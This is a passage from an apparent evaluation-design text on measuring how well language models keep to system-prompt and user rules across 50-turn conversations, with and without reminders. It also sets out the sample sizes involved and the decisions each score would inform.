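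The evaluator should measure each condition at turns 2, 10, 20 and 50, with the same task at each depth. The evaluator can do this in a copy of the conversation, as in Zhu and Yuan's checks, so that the measurement doesn't affect later turns. For agents, the evaluator should also record the number of tool calls and tokens. Saving the exact text sent to the model lets the evaluator separately count failures in which compaction had deleted the rule.

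Tests should score prohibitions and requirements separately, because an average could stay level while adherence to one rose and adherence to the other fell. Models should also follow both about equally well at turn 2, so that a harder rule isn't mistaken for one that decays faster.

The evaluator should give the same rule in the system prompt in some conversations and in a user message in others. The test should also include a user's rule that no reminder mentions. If the model follows that rule less often when reminders about other rules are turned on, the reminders are distracting it from the rule. If adherence stays the same, the reminders do not weaken the rule, but they do not protect it from decay either.

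The full design has 20 combinations of five conditions, two kinds of rule and two sources. With 200 conversations per combination, the evaluator would have to run 4,000 conversations of 50 turns and score 16,000 replies. A model developer could do that for a major release, but most operators couldn't. An operator could begin by testing its most important rule, at the depth its customers usually reach, with reminders on and off. That takes 400 conversations and would be enough to tell X from Y.

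The scores would inform different decisions:

| Score | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| Adherence with reminders | Whether the operator should release the product |
| Adherence without reminders | Which model to choose for a different harness |
| Fall in adherence from turn 2 to turn 50 without reminders | Whether the model's developer should do more training against decay |
| Reminder effect, measured for each reminder | Whether the operator should keep that reminder |
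| Adherence when some reminders fail | How much to spend on monitoring reminders, and which rules software should enforce instead |
| Adherence to a user's rule that no reminder mentions | What the operator can promise users about their own instructions |

An operator can measure most of these for its own product, but not easily for every model it might buy. Model developers can more easily publish adherence without reminders at several conversation depths, because they already run long conversations before each release and can spread the cost over all their customers. The operator would still have to test its own reminders, since their effect depends on the harness that sends them.
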